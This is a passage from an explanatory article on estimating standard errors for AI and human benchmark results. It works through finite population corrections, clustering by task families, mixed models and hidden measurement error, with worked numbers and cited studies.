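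Suppose the list has *N* tasks and researchers draw *n* of them at random, without drawing any task twice. The *sampling fraction* is *f* = *n*/*N*. Let τ² now be the variance of the *N* true task means, with *N* − 1 as the divisor.

Imagine first that the true mean of every drawn task is known. The true mean of one randomly drawn task has variance *v* = τ²(*N* − 1)/*N*. Two draws are slightly negatively related, because drawing a hard task leaves a somewhat easier remainder. To find their covariance *c*, imagine drawing the whole list. The sum is then certain, so its variance, *Nv* + *N*(*N* − 1)*c*, must be zero. This gives *c* = −*v*/(*N* − 1) = −τ²/*N*. For *n* draws, the variance of the average is

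[*nv* + *n*(*n* − 1)*c*]/*n*² = (τ²/*n*) × (*N* − *n*)/*N* = (1 − *f*)τ²/*n*.

The factor 1 − *f* is the *finite population correction*. It shrinks to zero as the sample approaches the full list, because fewer tasks are left out.

*Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026), a paper on replacing a long AI benchmark with a subset of its items, uses an equivalent correction. It treats each model's score on each item as fixed, so the error falls to zero once the subset contains every item. Wu and colleagues also treat each question's outcome as a fixed success or failure. That simplification doesn't suit tasks with a few human answers each, because noise remains even after researchers have tested every task.

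The noise adds its usual σ²/(*nm*), so that

Var(*A*) = (1 − *f*)τ²/*n* + σ²/(*nm*).

The second part has no finite-population correction because the supply of possible respondents is practically unlimited. Textbook versions include one. In *Two-Stage Cluster Sampling Variance Derivation*, a set of course notes that derives the formula from the law of total variance, each sampled group is finite, so measuring every member removes the noise within that group.

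To estimate this variance from data, recall that *S*², the sample variance of the task means, estimates τ² + σ²/*m*. Putting *S*² − σ²/*m* in place of τ² gives

(1 − *f*)(*S*² − σ²/*m*)/*n* + σ²/(*nm*) = (1 − *f*)*S*²/*n* + *f*σ²/(*nm*).

If the eight tasks came at random from a list of 20, *f* is 0.4. The two parts of the variance are 0.6 × 0.1384/8 = 0.0104 and 0.4 × 0.167/32 = 0.0021. They add up to 0.0125, and the standard error is the square root of that, 0.112.

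When *f* is 0, only *S*²/*n* remains, which gives the task-mean standard error of 0.132. When *f* is 1, only σ²/(*nm*) remains, which gives the fixed-task standard error of 0.072. People can therefore agree on the formula but report different standard errors because they disagree about the length of the list. For values of *f* between 0 and 1, the formula requires that the tasks be drawn at random from the list. If researchers choose the eight easiest tasks from a list of 20, no value of *f* will correct the estimate.

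### What happens when analysts leave out a part

To use the full formula, analysts must know *N* and estimate σ² separately. They often use only the spread of the task means instead, either as *S*²/*n* or, when they know *N*, as (1 − *f*)*S*²/*n*. Either can be wrong, and the errors can be derived from the expected value of *S*².

The plain formula, *S*²/*n*, has expected value τ²/*n* + σ²/(*nm*). The true variance is (1 − *f*)τ²/*n* + σ²/(*nm*), so the plain formula is too large by *f*τ²/*n* on average, because it treats the tasks as a sample from an infinite list.

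The formula (1 − *f*)*S*²/*n* has expected value (1 − *f*)τ²/*n* + (1 − *f*)σ²/(*nm*). The first term, for variation between tasks, is correct. The second term, for noise from people, should not be multiplied by 1 − *f*, because testing a larger share of the tasks does not make the four answers to each task more precise. The formula is therefore too small by *f*σ²/(*nm*) on average.

The table applies the three formulas to the eight tasks, with lists of different lengths.

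| Tasks on the list | Sampling fraction *f* | Standard error, full formula | From *S*²/*n* | From (1 − *f*)*S*²/*n* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 1 | 0.072 | 0.132 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.087 | 0.132 | 0.059 |
| 20 | 0.4 | 0.112 | 0.132 | 0.102 |
| 80 | 0.1 | 0.127 | 0.132 | 0.125 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.132 | 0.132 | 0.132 |

The zero in the top row is plainly wrong, since a different group of 32 people would have given a different average.

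The true variance is at least (1 − *f*)τ²/*n*, so the plain formula overstates it by at most a fraction *f*/(1 − *f*). The true variance is also at least σ²/(*nm*), so the other formula understates it by at most a fraction *f*. If researchers test 5% of a list, the plain formula makes the standard error at most 2.6% too large on average, which most analysts would not worry about.

Jeff, a contributor to the mailing list for the statistics program Stata, gave the same three estimators and their expected values, following William Cochran's textbook *Sampling Techniques* (1977). Stata then offered only the two incomplete ones, and Jeff recommended the plain formula over the one with the correction. The plain formula's error at least makes intervals too wide instead of too narrow. *Multistage sampling*, an online textbook chapter, instead suggests multiplying by 1 − *f* when the sampling fraction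 is not close to zero. That is riskier when each task has only a few answers. An analyst who knows *N* and has two or more answers per task can compute the missing term and needs neither shortcut.

Survey statisticians call the plain formula the *ultimate-cluster* approximation. A national survey may select counties, then neighborhoods within them, then households and people. The analyst groups everyone selected from one county into a single unit, treats these units as independent random draws, and calculates the standard error only from how much they differ. In an evaluation, the corresponding unit is a task together with its responses.

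West, in *Accounting for Multi-stage Sample Designs in Complex Sample Variance Estimation*, tested the approximation on 7,356 women in the US National Survey of Family Growth. The survey first selected counties or groups of counties, then small areas of one or more census blocks within them. West estimated the proportions who had ever married, had ever had sex with a man and were using a birth control pill. West computed the standard errors from both stages, with the sampling fraction for counties set at 0.0001, and then from the counties alone. The two sets differed by no more than 0.0000002. For marriage, both were 0.0126088. With a fraction of 0.01, the standard errors from both stages were less than 0.2% lower than those from the counties alone.

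The formula predicts this agreement. As West explains, it multiplies the variance from the later stages by the first-stage sampling fraction, so when that fraction is 1% or less, the later stages hardly matter. The demonstration supports the shortcut for large surveys that sample a small part of a country, but not for eight tasks drawn from a list of 20.

The same survey also has some fixed units, 28 large metropolitan areas that were certain to be included. The survey's staff divide the small areas within each metropolitan area into groups and measure how much the groups differ. Differences between metropolitan areas do not count as sampling error, just as differences between tasks do not count in the fixed-task standard error.

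At larger sampling fractions the choice of formula matters. Escobar and Berger (2013), in *A Jackknife Variance Estimator for Self-Weighted Two-Stage Samples*, repeatedly sampled from a labor-force population of 4,302 people in 345 clusters and estimated the ratio of weekly wages to hours worked. They compared the average variance estimate with the actual variance over 100,000 samples. With two people per sampled cluster, the results were:

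| Share of clusters sampled | Error of the plain estimator | Error after multiplying by 1 − *f* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6% | +4.5% | −1.5% |
| 23% | +18.1% | −9.3% |
| 41% | +37.2% | −18.5% |
| 46% | +44.8% | −22.4% |

The eight-task example is close to the third row. With *f* at 0.4, the plain formula overstates the variance by 39% and the other understates it by 17%. At 46%, nominal 95% intervals in the simulation contained the true ratio 97.9% of the time with the plain formula and 91.3% with the other.

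When six people were sampled per cluster, which in many clusters meant everyone, the plain estimator was 82.7% too high at the largest sampling fraction, and the adjusted one was only 2.0% too low. Little noise remained within clusters, so shrinking it by mistake did little harm. Escobar and Berger warn that ignoring the second stage can bias the variance, especially when the sampling fraction is large or when clusters differ little from one another. When clusters differ little, as with human answers to tasks of similar difficulty, most of the true variance comes from noise within clusters, and multiplying by 1 − *f* wrongly removes part of it. Escobar and Berger's own estimator, which includes the second stage, was within 1.3% of the actual variance whenever the sample included at least 23% of the clusters and two people from each.

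AI benchmarks often involve short lists too. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from 12 software repositories, to predict how much a score would vary between random selections of 40 problems. Here a repository corresponds to a task, and its problems to the responses. One design randomly selected 8 of the 10 repositories that had at least five problems, and then five problems from each. With finite population corrections, the formula predicted a standard deviation 0.96 times that of 40 problems drawn at random from all 500, and the median measured value was also 0.96. Without the corrections, it predicted 1.24. Across the designs on this benchmark, leaving out the corrections caused errors of 25% to 35%.

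### Is the list really the whole of interest?

The formulas assume that the quantity to estimate has already been chosen, so the case for treating the tasks as fixed depends on how often people want to know about one particular list of tasks. The tasks are fixed if unlimited answers to every task on that list would settle the question. If someone would still ask how people do on other tasks, the fixed-task standard error leaves out part of the uncertainty.

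The statistician W. Edwards Deming made a similar distinction between two kinds of study in *On Probability As a Basis For Action* (1975). He calls a study *enumerative* if it aims to estimate how many units in a given list belong to some class, as when a buyer needs a fair price for an inventory. An *analytic* study aims to improve future results by guiding action on the process that produces the units. Tests of wheat varieties, drugs and manufacturing processes are analytic.

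Even a complete list may be only a sample when the conclusions extend beyond it. Deming and Stephan (1941), in *On the interpretation of censuses as samples*, observe that a census has to be complete if its purpose is to count the population on a given date. For scientific generalizations and decisions, however, "a census is only a sample", because past data are used to draw conclusions about the future. Similarly, testing every question on a benchmark makes the sampling fraction *f* equal to 1 only if the claim is about that benchmark.

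Some claims are only about a fixed set of tasks, such as a claim about a score on a public exam, or about whether a contractor reached the required score on a published set of tasks. Wu and colleagues designed their method for organizations that repeatedly test many versions of a model on the same questions. The tasks are fixed if the organization only wants to know whether a new version has become worse on those questions. But it may be running the tests to find out whether users will notice a decline, and the tasks can't be treated as fixed for that purpose.

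One duty on the list, such as answering a customer's complaint, can cover thousands of complaints, and an evaluation has to pick particular ones. If all four respondents handle the same complaint, the spread of their results reflects only differences between people, and the fixed-task standard error leaves out the variation from the choice of complaint. If each respondent handles a different, randomly chosen complaint, the spread includes both sources of variation, and the fixed-task formula is correct, unchanged, for the whole duty.

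Readers also tend to generalize further than the statistics allow. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) applies an old warning from psychology, Herbert Clark's "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" of 1973, to claims about the AI model GPT-4. Clark used a thought experiment that Coleman had proposed in 1964. Two experimenters each want to know whether people perform a task better on nouns than on verbs, and each picks a different random set of words. Both want to draw a conclusion about nouns and verbs in general, but each has tested only particular words. If their analysis treats the words as fixed, a result can be statistically significant and still fail to hold for other words. (Wang's objection to error bars based only on repeated runs is closely related.)

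Defenders of the fixed-task view can reply that the super-population Miller assumes is hypothetical. For most benchmarks, nobody drew the tasks at random. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 17.1% used random sampling for at least some of their items, including 7.0% that used it for all of them. Another 12.3% relied entirely on convenience sampling, which means using readily available data. If the tasks were not sampled from a population, it is not obvious what the between-task part of the standard error measures.

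The standard error over tasks can sensibly be read as a measure of how much the average would change if another team remade the benchmark, following the same instructions and using similar sources to write eight new tasks. The spread of scores across the existing tasks gives a rough idea of that change. This interpretation works best when the procedure is explicit, as when a program generates the tasks or the designers write down rules that others could follow. It works poorly when the designers chose tasks to balance one another, because the average of such a set may vary less from one version to the next than the average of independently drawn tasks would.

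The fact that the tasks were not drawn at random is therefore a reason to be less confident about other tasks, and a smaller standard error does not reflect that. The smaller standard error is legitimate only if the claim is limited to the tasks studied. An analyst could write that people succeed on 56% of attempts at these eight tasks, with a standard error of 7 percentage points. For a claim about tasks of this kind in general, the standard error would be 13 points, and even that assumes the eight are typical.

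The tasks in a benchmark may not be representative of the tasks we want to draw conclusions about. Bean and colleagues describe a benchmark that reuses questions from an exam taken without a calculator. The exam's writers chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so results on those questions would not predict performance on larger numbers, where language models struggle. Neither the standard error that treats tasks as fixed nor the one that treats them as a random sample would account for this problem. But the fixed-task standard error would at least still apply to a true claim about how well the model did on that exam.

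## The case for clustering corrections when tasks come in groups

Test writers often produce tasks in groups, such as several questions about one passage, one template filled with different numbers, or many jobs from one occupation. If a passage is confusing, people do worse on every question about it. The task means within such a group are positively correlated, so the task-mean standard error, which assumes independent tasks, is usually too small.

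A *clustered standard error* allows observations in the same group to be related in any way, as long as the groups are independent of one another. The observations can be single responses grouped by task, or task means grouped by passage or occupation.

### The formula

Subtract the overall average *A* from every observation and add up these deviations within each group. Then square each group's sum, add the squares, and divide by the square of the number of observations. With *M* observations, and *Dⱼ* for the sum of the deviations in group *j*,

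Var(*A*) ≈ Σ*Dⱼ*²/*M*².

The error of the average, *A* − μ, is the sum of every observation's difference from μ, divided by *M*. We can add up those differences one group at a time. The group sums are independent, so the variance of their total is the sum of their variances. The square of one group's sum is a poor estimate of that sum's variance, but over many groups the estimation errors largely cancel. This holds regardless of how observations within a group are related.

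Miller writes the same formula as the ordinary variance plus a correction. If a group has two observations with deviations *a* and *b*, the squared sum is *a*² + *b*² + 2*ab*. The squares contribute to the ordinary variance, and the cross-product 2*ab* contributes to the correction. The cross-product is positive when both observations lie on the same side of the average and negative when they lie on opposite sides. If the cross-products cancel over the whole data set, the correction is zero.

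### Responses grouped by task

In the example with eight tasks and four responses each, the average is 0.5625, so a success deviates by 0.4375 and a failure by −0.5625. All four responses to task 1 are successes, so their deviations sum to 1.75, which squares to 3.06. Over all eight tasks, the squared sums total 15.5, of which 7.875 comes from the squares of single deviations and 7.625 from cross-products. Dividing 15.5 by 32² gives 0.0151, whose square root, 0.123, is the clustered standard error. Without the cross-products it would be 0.088, almost the same as the pooled standard error.

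The result is close to the task-mean standard error of 0.132 for a simple reason. If every task has *m* responses, the deviations within task *i* add up to *m*(*X*ᵢ − *A*), where *X*ᵢ is the task mean. There are *nm* observations, so

Σ*m*²(*X*ᵢ − *A*)²/(*nm*)² = Σ(*X*ᵢ − *A*)²/*n*² = (*n* − 1)*S*²/*n*² = (*S*²/*n*) × (*n* − 1)/*n*.

The number of responses cancels, leaving the task-mean variance times (*n* − 1)/*n*. With eight tasks that factor is 7/8, which explains the difference between the standard errors of 0.123 and 0.132. Many statistics programs multiply the clustered variance by *n*/(*n* − 1), which makes the two results identical.

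An analyst who works with task means needs no further correction for repeated answers to the same task, but an analyst whose data has one row per response needs to cluster by task. Without clustering, the analysis pools repeated measurements of one unit as if they were independent. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites Hurlbert's term for this mistake from ecology, "sacrificial pseudoreplication".

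The match is exact only when every task has the same number of responses. Otherwise, a plain average over all responses gives a task with 22 responses more than five times the weight of a task with 4, and the clustered standard error applies to that weighted average. Averaging within tasks first gives every task equal weight.

### Tasks grouped into families

Averaging within tasks doesn't help when the tasks themselves are related. Call a group of related tasks a *family*, and suppose the eight tasks are questions about four passages, with tasks 1 and 2 about one passage, tasks 3 and 4 about another, and so on. The family means are 1, 0.75, 0.375 and 0.125. Their squared distances from 0.5625 add up to 0.453. Dividing by 3 gives a sample variance of 0.151, dividing by 4 gives 0.0378, and the square root is 0.194. (This includes the adjustment for the number of groups; without it, the formula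 gives 0.168.)

The standard error is now 47% larger than the 0.132 calculated from the task means. It is also less reliable, because four family means leave only three degrees of freedom for estimating their spread. A 95% interval therefore needs a multiplier of 3.18 instead of 1.96, and would run from below 0 to above 1.

The clustered standard error depends heavily on how the tasks are paired. Neighboring tasks in the example had similar results, so the families differ greatly from one another. If task 1 shared a passage with task 8, task 2 with task 7, task 3 with task 6 and task 4 with task 5, the clustered standard error would be 0.036. Averaged over all 105 ways of pairing the eight tasks, the clustered variance exactly equals the task-mean variance. Meaningless families therefore cause no bias on average, but with only four families, a single estimate can be much too high or too low.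 Analysts should define the families before they see the results, since otherwise they could choose a grouping that gives the standard error they want.

For larger families, the design effect also applies to tasks within a family. If each family has *k* tasks and the means of two tasks in the same family have correlation *r*, the variance of the average is 1 + (*k* − 1)*r* times what it would be if the tasks were independent.

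When each task has only a few human answers, *r* is lower because each task mean contains more independent noise. For example, the human answers to *Humanity's First Exam* have a between-task variance of about 0.03 and a within-task variance of about 0.13. If half of the between-task variance came from differences between families of ten tasks, then with unlimited answers *r* would be 0.5 and clustering would multiply the standard error by 2.3. With four answers per task, *r* would be 0.015/(0.03 + 0.13/4) = 0.24 and the multiplier would be 1.8. Multipliers measured on AI models with many runs per task may therefore be too large for human data.

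Miller measured the effect of clustering for Anthropic's models on three tests. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage, and MGSM has the same grade-school math problems in ten languages. The last column is the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio.

| Test | Questions | Groups | Clustered ÷ unclustered standard error | Equivalent number of independent questions |
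| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 passages | 3.05 | 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 problems | 1.88 | 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 1.10 | 2,890 |

RACE-H has about a third as many questions as DROP, but its effective number of independent questions is nearly three times as large. This is partly because DROP has about 16 questions per passage and RACE-H has about three. The correlation within groups also differs. If the groups are treated as equal in size, the ratios imply that *r* is about 0.54 for DROP, 0.28 for MGSM and 0.09 for RACE-H. Miller concludes from these results that the reading comprehension intervals in the Llama 3 technical report were probably too narrow.

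Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, found the same pattern in simulated scores for 250 groups of questions under three settings. The clustered standard error averaged about 1.4 times the ordinary one with the weakest correlation, 1.6 times with a stronger correlation, and 2.1 times with the strongest correlation and larger groups. Mandujano Reyes also notes that the clustered formula remains valid when some passages have nearly redundant questions and others don't, because it doesn't assume the same correlation for every passage.

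### When correlation is not a reason to cluster

In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2022) argue that whether to cluster depends on how researchers selected the units and assigned any treatments, and that correlation within groups does not settle the question. They argue against a rule that these ratios might suggest, which is to compute both standard errors and report the clustered one if it is larger.

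The simplest case is a random sample of people from a country. Each person entered the sample independently, so ordinary sampling theory gives the right standard error for average income. Clustering by region would increase the standard error, because incomes within a region are correlated, and make the interval too wide.

The same holds for tasks. Suppose a study has 40 tasks, ten from each of four occupations. The average task means in the four occupations are 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and within each occupation the task means have a sample variance of 0.05. The right standard error for these data depends on how the researchers got the tasks:

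| How researchers chose the 40 tasks | Standard error |
| --- | --- |
| Ten at random from each occupation, and the claim covers only these four occupations | 0.035 |
| All 40 at random from one large pool of tasks | 0.049 |
| Four occupations at random from a list of ten, then ten tasks from each | 0.102 |
| Four occupations at random from a very long list, then ten tasks from each | 0.129 |

Every row uses the same data, with the same correlation within occupations. The ordinary clustered standard error is appropriate only for the bottom row. If the four occupations are the only ones of interest, it is almost four times too large.

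The row with a list of ten uses a weighted average. If *q* is the share of all families that the study includes, the variance is

*q* × (variance with the families fixed) + (1 − *q*) × (clustered variance).

Here *q* is 0.4, the variance with the families fixed is 0.05/40 = 0.00125, and the clustered variance is 0.0667/4 = 0.0167. Their weighted average is 0.0105, which gives a standard error of 0.102. This is the formula for a finite list of tasks, applied to families. Abadie and colleagues derive a weighted average of the same form for the variance of an estimated treatment effect.

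In an earlier draft of the paper, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) used a simulation to show that clustering can make the standard error much too large. They created a population of 10 million units in 100 groups. A treatment raised the outcome by 1 in half of the groups and lowered it by 1 in the other half, so its average effect was zero. They repeatedly sampled about 1% of the units at random and assigned the treatment at random. The ordinary standard error was 0.007, and its 95% intervals contained the true effect 95.0% of the time. The clustered standard error was 0.051, and its intervals contained the true effect 100.0% of the time.

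If the 100 groups had been a random draw from 1,000, the clustered standard error would have been the right one. Researchers can't tell from the sample which is the case, because it contains no information about unsampled groups, so they have to know how the sample was drawn.

Leaving out the clustering correction can also give the wrong standard error, as an analysis of US census data from 2000 shows. Abadie and colleagues estimated the difference in earnings between people with and without some college education, using data on 2.6 million people in the 50 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico. The ordinary standard error was 0.0012, and the one clustered by state was 0.0269. Their method, which accounts for the data covering every state and for college attendance varying between states, gave 0.0035, about three times the ordinary value and about an eighth of the clustered one.

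Whether to cluster the standard error of an average under a single condition depends only on how the tasks were selected. For a comparison between conditions, it also depends on how the conditions were assigned. A study might compare people who work with an AI assistant to people who work without one, allowing the assistant for some passages and forbidding it for others. All the questions about a passage then fall under the same condition, so the standard error of the difference has to be clustered by passage even if the questions are a random sample.

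### Choosing the level

By this reasoning, researchers should cluster a task suite at the highest level they drew at random. If they drew websites, then passages from each website, then questions about each passage, they should cluster by website. The differences between website averages already include the variation from passages, questions and people. Clustering by passage would leave out the uncertainty from drawing these websites rather than others.

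Levels above the highest random level are fixed. For a claim about human performance on the nine AI benchmarks that Ying and colleagues sampled, the questions are the highest random level, and only the spread of task means within each benchmark counts toward the standard error. A claim about AI benchmarks in general would make the benchmarks the highest random level, with only nine groups.

MGSM's questions can be grouped by problem, into 250 groups, or by language, into ten. Miller clusters by problem, which makes sense if the problems represent a wider set of grade-school problems and the claim is only about those ten languages. Scores may well be correlated within a language too, but that adds uncertainty only if the claim extends to other languages.

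Clustering by family also takes care of people who answer several tasks in the same family. Researchers who ask someone to read a long passage will usually want that person to answer all the questions about it, and the person's skill then affects all of those answers. The formula allows for this, provided nobody answers questions about two different passages. (When people do, clustering by person, or by both person and task, becomes necessary.)

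Clustering at the broadest level, which some textbooks advise as the safe choice, can make the standard error far too large, as in the simulation with 100 groups, or too small. If all the tasks belong to one family, the deviations from the overall average add up to zero, so the unadjusted formula gives a standard error of zero. With a handful of families, the standard error is still biased downward, but less severely. *GYROval* cites about 50 groups as a standard minimum, and Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that clustered intervals contained the true value too rarely in small samples.

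### Families chosen by hand

The rule assumes that researchers drew something at random, but they rarely draw task families that way. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, by the AI evaluation organization METR, used 97 longer tasks from 46 families and 66 very short tasks from five families. One family consists of making crossword puzzles of different sizes. METR chose the short tasks to represent small steps in software work: file selection, sorting alerts, routing requests, code completion and arithmetic. It defined the families because performance within them is correlated, but Abadie and colleagues consider that an insufficient reason to cluster. A critic could say that without a sampling design no level of clustering is correct, so clustering by family is as arbitrary as not clustering.

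One reply is that the same criticism applies to the ordinary standard error. If the tasks weren't drawn at random either, treating them as independent is also an assumption, and usually a less believable one. Researchers who test people on ten crossword tasks learn a lot about crosswords and little about file selection. Abadie and colleagues object to using a model of the correlations to decide whether to cluster, because researchers then have to make assumptions about how the errors are structured. But researchers who choose tasks by hand have to make some such assumptions anyway, unless they limit their claims to the tasks they tested.

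To choose the level at which to cluster, researchers can again imagine another team remaking the test. If a syllabus prescribes the topics of an exam, a second team would write new questions on the same topics, so the topics are fixed and the questions vary. If the first team happened to choose crosswords and the second might have chosen sudoku, the task families vary as well, and researchers should cluster the standard error by family.

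Later results from METR suggest that a few similar tasks can greatly affect an estimate. By March 2026 the suite had grown to about 230 tasks in about 80 families of 1 to 20 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete half of the tasks that take people 12 hours. Without the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite, that figure fell to just over 7 hours. Nearly all of the change came from five machine-learning research tasks. Most of these involve optimizing something, which the model seems to be especially good at. METR considers the selection of tasks the main source of uncertainty in its estimates.

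METR computes its intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap that resamples task families, then tasks, then attempts. The last two steps count some of the variation twice, which probably makes the intervals somewhat too wide.

METR also gives each task a weight of one over the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts four times as much as a family with one task, instead of 16 times. Without such weights, the five families of short tasks would have made up almost 40% of the original suite. To include the weights in the clustered formula, one multiplies each deviation from the weighted average by the task's weight before adding within families, and divides by the square of the total weight instead of *M*². The target is then a weighted average rather than the plain average over tasks.

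A more serious difficulty is that designers rarely choose families at random. As with single tasks, deliberately balancing the selection can make the standard error too large. Designers may also favor families that are convenient to test. METR notes that a computer program scores all of its tasks, that none involves interaction with other autonomous agents, and that the environments typically don't change unless the person or AI system acts on them. Every family shares these features, so the differences between families can't show how much the features affect the average.

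## The case for modelling tasks and answers together

With the methods described so far, an analyst averages the responses within each task or family and then studies the averages. The alternative is to fit one equation for the individual responses to all the data at once. Supporters argue that this forces analysts to list the sources of variation, and that it estimates the size of each one as well as the overall average.

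### The mixed model

For response *j* to task *i*, the simplest such equation is

*Y*ᵢⱼ = μ + *a*ᵢ + *e*ᵢⱼ.

Here μ is the average over the population of tasks, and *a*ᵢ is the difference between task *i*'s true mean and μ. The *residual* *e*ᵢⱼ is whatever remains, such as the respondent's skill and luck. Statisticians call this a *mixed model* because μ is a fixed unknown number while the task effects *a*ᵢ are random draws. The task effects and residuals both have mean 0, and their variances are the same between-task variance τ² and within-task variance σ² as before. Most software also assumes that the task effects and residuals follow normal distributions (bell curves).

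Restricted maximum likelihood, the usual fitting method, gives the same estimates for the eight tasks as before: an average of 0.5625 with a standard error of 0.132, a τ² of 0.097 and a σ² of 0.167.

The fit also gives an estimate of each task's true mean, which lies between the observed mean *X*ᵢ and the overall average *A*:

*A* + [τ²/(τ² + σ²/*m*)] × (*X*ᵢ − *A*).

For task 1 this is 0.5625 + 0.70 × 0.4375 = 0.87, and for task 8, which nobody solved, it is 0.17. Statisticians call this adjustment *shrinkage*. It is stronger when there are fewer answers or the answers are noisier.

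The factor of 0.70 is the *reliability* of the task means, the share of their variance that comes from true differences between tasks. High reliability means that a repetition would give similar results, but those results can still be inaccurate. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high.

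### The logistic form

The linear equation fits successes and failures awkwardly, because μ + *a*ᵢ can fall below 0 or rise above 1. The logistic form avoids this by working with the logarithm of the odds. If *p*ᵢ is the chance that a randomly chosen person solves task *i*, then

log[*p*ᵢ/(1 − *p*ᵢ)] = *b* + *u*ᵢ,

where *b* is the average log-odds and *u*ᵢ is a random task effect, usually with a normal distribution. A large negative *u*ᵢ means a hard task. The equation has no separate residual, because a success or failure with probability *p*ᵢ already has variance *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ). This is an example of a *generalized linear mixed model*.

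To estimate the average success rate, an analyst has to convert each task's log-odds into a probability and then average over the distribution of tasks. Converting *b* directly into a probability generally gives a different answer. For example, suppose two tasks have log-odds of 3 and −1. Their probabilities are 0.95 and 0.27, which average 0.61. But their average log-odds is 1, which corresponds to a probability of 0.73.

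### Generalizability theory

Educational researchers have used the same decomposition to plan tests since the 1970s. In *generalizability theory*, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, a person's score is a sample from a "universe" of scores they could have received with other questions or graders, or on other days. Researchers use the theory to estimate how well the observed score generalizes to that universe.

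A *generalizability study* first estimates the variance from each source. A *decision study* then uses those estimates to predict the precision of untried designs. For the designs considered so far, the prediction for *n*′ tasks and *m*′ responses per task is τ²/*n*′ + σ²/(*n*′*m*′).

The same estimates have other uses. Suppose a researcher wants to rank the eight tasks by difficulty with a reliability of 0.9. The reliability with *m* responses per task is τ²/(τ² + σ²/*m*), so the researcher needs about 16 responses per task instead of four.

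The theory also covers sources of variation that affect all tasks together. For example, the wording of the instructions may shift everyone's performance by an amount that varies between wordings with variance κ². If a study uses *v* wordings equally often on every task, the variance of the average gains a term κ²/*v*. With a single wording, adding tasks or people does not reduce that term. The shift cancels when researchers compare two groups that received the same wording, provided it affects both groups equally.

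### Mixed models on 22 language models

Keller and colleagues at NIST also used logistic mixed models to estimate generalized accuracy, and compared these models with methods that only average scores. Their three benchmarks were GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite.

On GPQA-Diamond, Keller and colleagues got similar estimates of accuracy from each method, but the simple average over questions gave the widest intervals, averages over repeated runs gave narrower ones, and the mixed model gave the narrowest. The simple average's intervals were still valid, so the mixed model's advantage here was precision.

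The fitted models also showed patterns that were not visible in the averages. Chemistry questions were especially hard for the language models. The question writers' own difficulty labels were only weakly related to the estimated difficulties, which may mean that different questions are hard for people and for language models, or that the labels are wrong.

In BIG-Bench Hard, a set of language models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables and on questions about whether an argument is logically valid. Their results on the table questions varied less between runs of the same question than on the logic questions, but more from question to question. Repeated runs would therefore reduce the standard error more on the logic questions, where more of the variance is within questions.

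Keller and colleagues acknowledge that the narrower intervals depend on the model being well specified. The usual assumption that task effects are normally distributed would poorly describe a benchmark with many easy questions and a few nearly impossible ones. Analysts can check some assumptions against the data, but a check on the shape of a distribution has little power with only eight tasks.

### Errors that affect every task

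A stronger reason to model all the sources of error together is that some of them do not appear in the spread of the task means at all. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) measured how much this matters for AI evaluations.

In the first evaluation, three AI judges decided whether 141 responses from AI systems were safe. Each judge rated every response eight times for each combination of five instruction wordings and three randomness settings, for a total of 50,760 ratings. The second evaluation used 200 multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMLU, with three tested models in place of the judges. In the third, AI judges rated the political ideology of 150 texts on a scale from 1 to 5.

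Messing then considered what a researcher would have reported after choosing only one wording, one judge (or tested model) and one randomness setting. There are 45 such combinations in each evaluation. For each one, Messing calculated the ordinary standard error from the spread of the item means, and another from the fitted variance components. The table shows how much smaller the ordinary one was, and how often each kind of 95% interval contained the average over the combinations. (For MMLU, the target was the tested model's own average.)

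| Evaluation | Shortfall of the ordinary standard error | Coverage, ordinary intervals | Coverage, mixed-model intervals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU questions | 57% | 93% | 93% |
| Safety ratings | 43% | 80% | 93% |
| Ideology ratings | 41% | 49% | 93% |

The ordinary standard error, here the task-mean standard error, was too small because every item had the same judge and the same wording. Their effect shifts the average without increasing the spread of the item means, as happens when strict human raters score every task.

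More items make the problem worse. In a simulation with effects from wording, judge and randomness setting, Messing found that ordinary 95% intervals contained the true average 45% of the time with 20 items and only 5% of the time with 2,000. This happened because the intervals shrank while the shared error stayed the same. Messing had rescaled the variances to make the effect of each source visible, so these percentages illustrate the mechanism and don't estimate how often real evaluations go wrong.

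The coverage figures in the table don't reflect error from the choice of items, because each combination used the same items as the average it was supposed to match. On MMLU, the ordinary intervals reached 93% coverage despite the largest shortfall, because the wording had little effect on two of the three tested models.

Messing also used a decision study to predict how changes to the safety evaluation's design would affect the variance. Doubling the number of items would reduce it by 38.7%, five more repetitions of each rating would reduce it by less than 0.1%, and relying on one judge would more than double it. In the ideology evaluation, Messing tested such predictions by using a subset of the data with 30 items as a pilot. The predicted variance was within 5.8% of the full study's figure when judges compared texts in pairs, but 25.5% too low when they used the 1-to-5 scale.

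The estimated shares of variance can change greatly with the form of the model. Disagreement between judges about particular items made up 44% of the variance in the safety ratings under a linear model and 87% under a logistic one. About 94% of the ratings were "safe", and when probabilities are near 100%, a small difference between them is a large difference in log-odds. Messing used the linear model for planning because the formulas for the variance of an average are on the probability scale.

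In a human study where everyone receives the same instructions, the wording is a fixed condition and adds no uncertainty to a claim about performance under those instructions. But if the claim is about how well people do the tasks however they are explained, the study has sampled only one wording, and the task-mean standard error is too small. A mixed model can't fix this afterwards, because data from a single wording contain no information about κ².

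### Balanced data give the same answer

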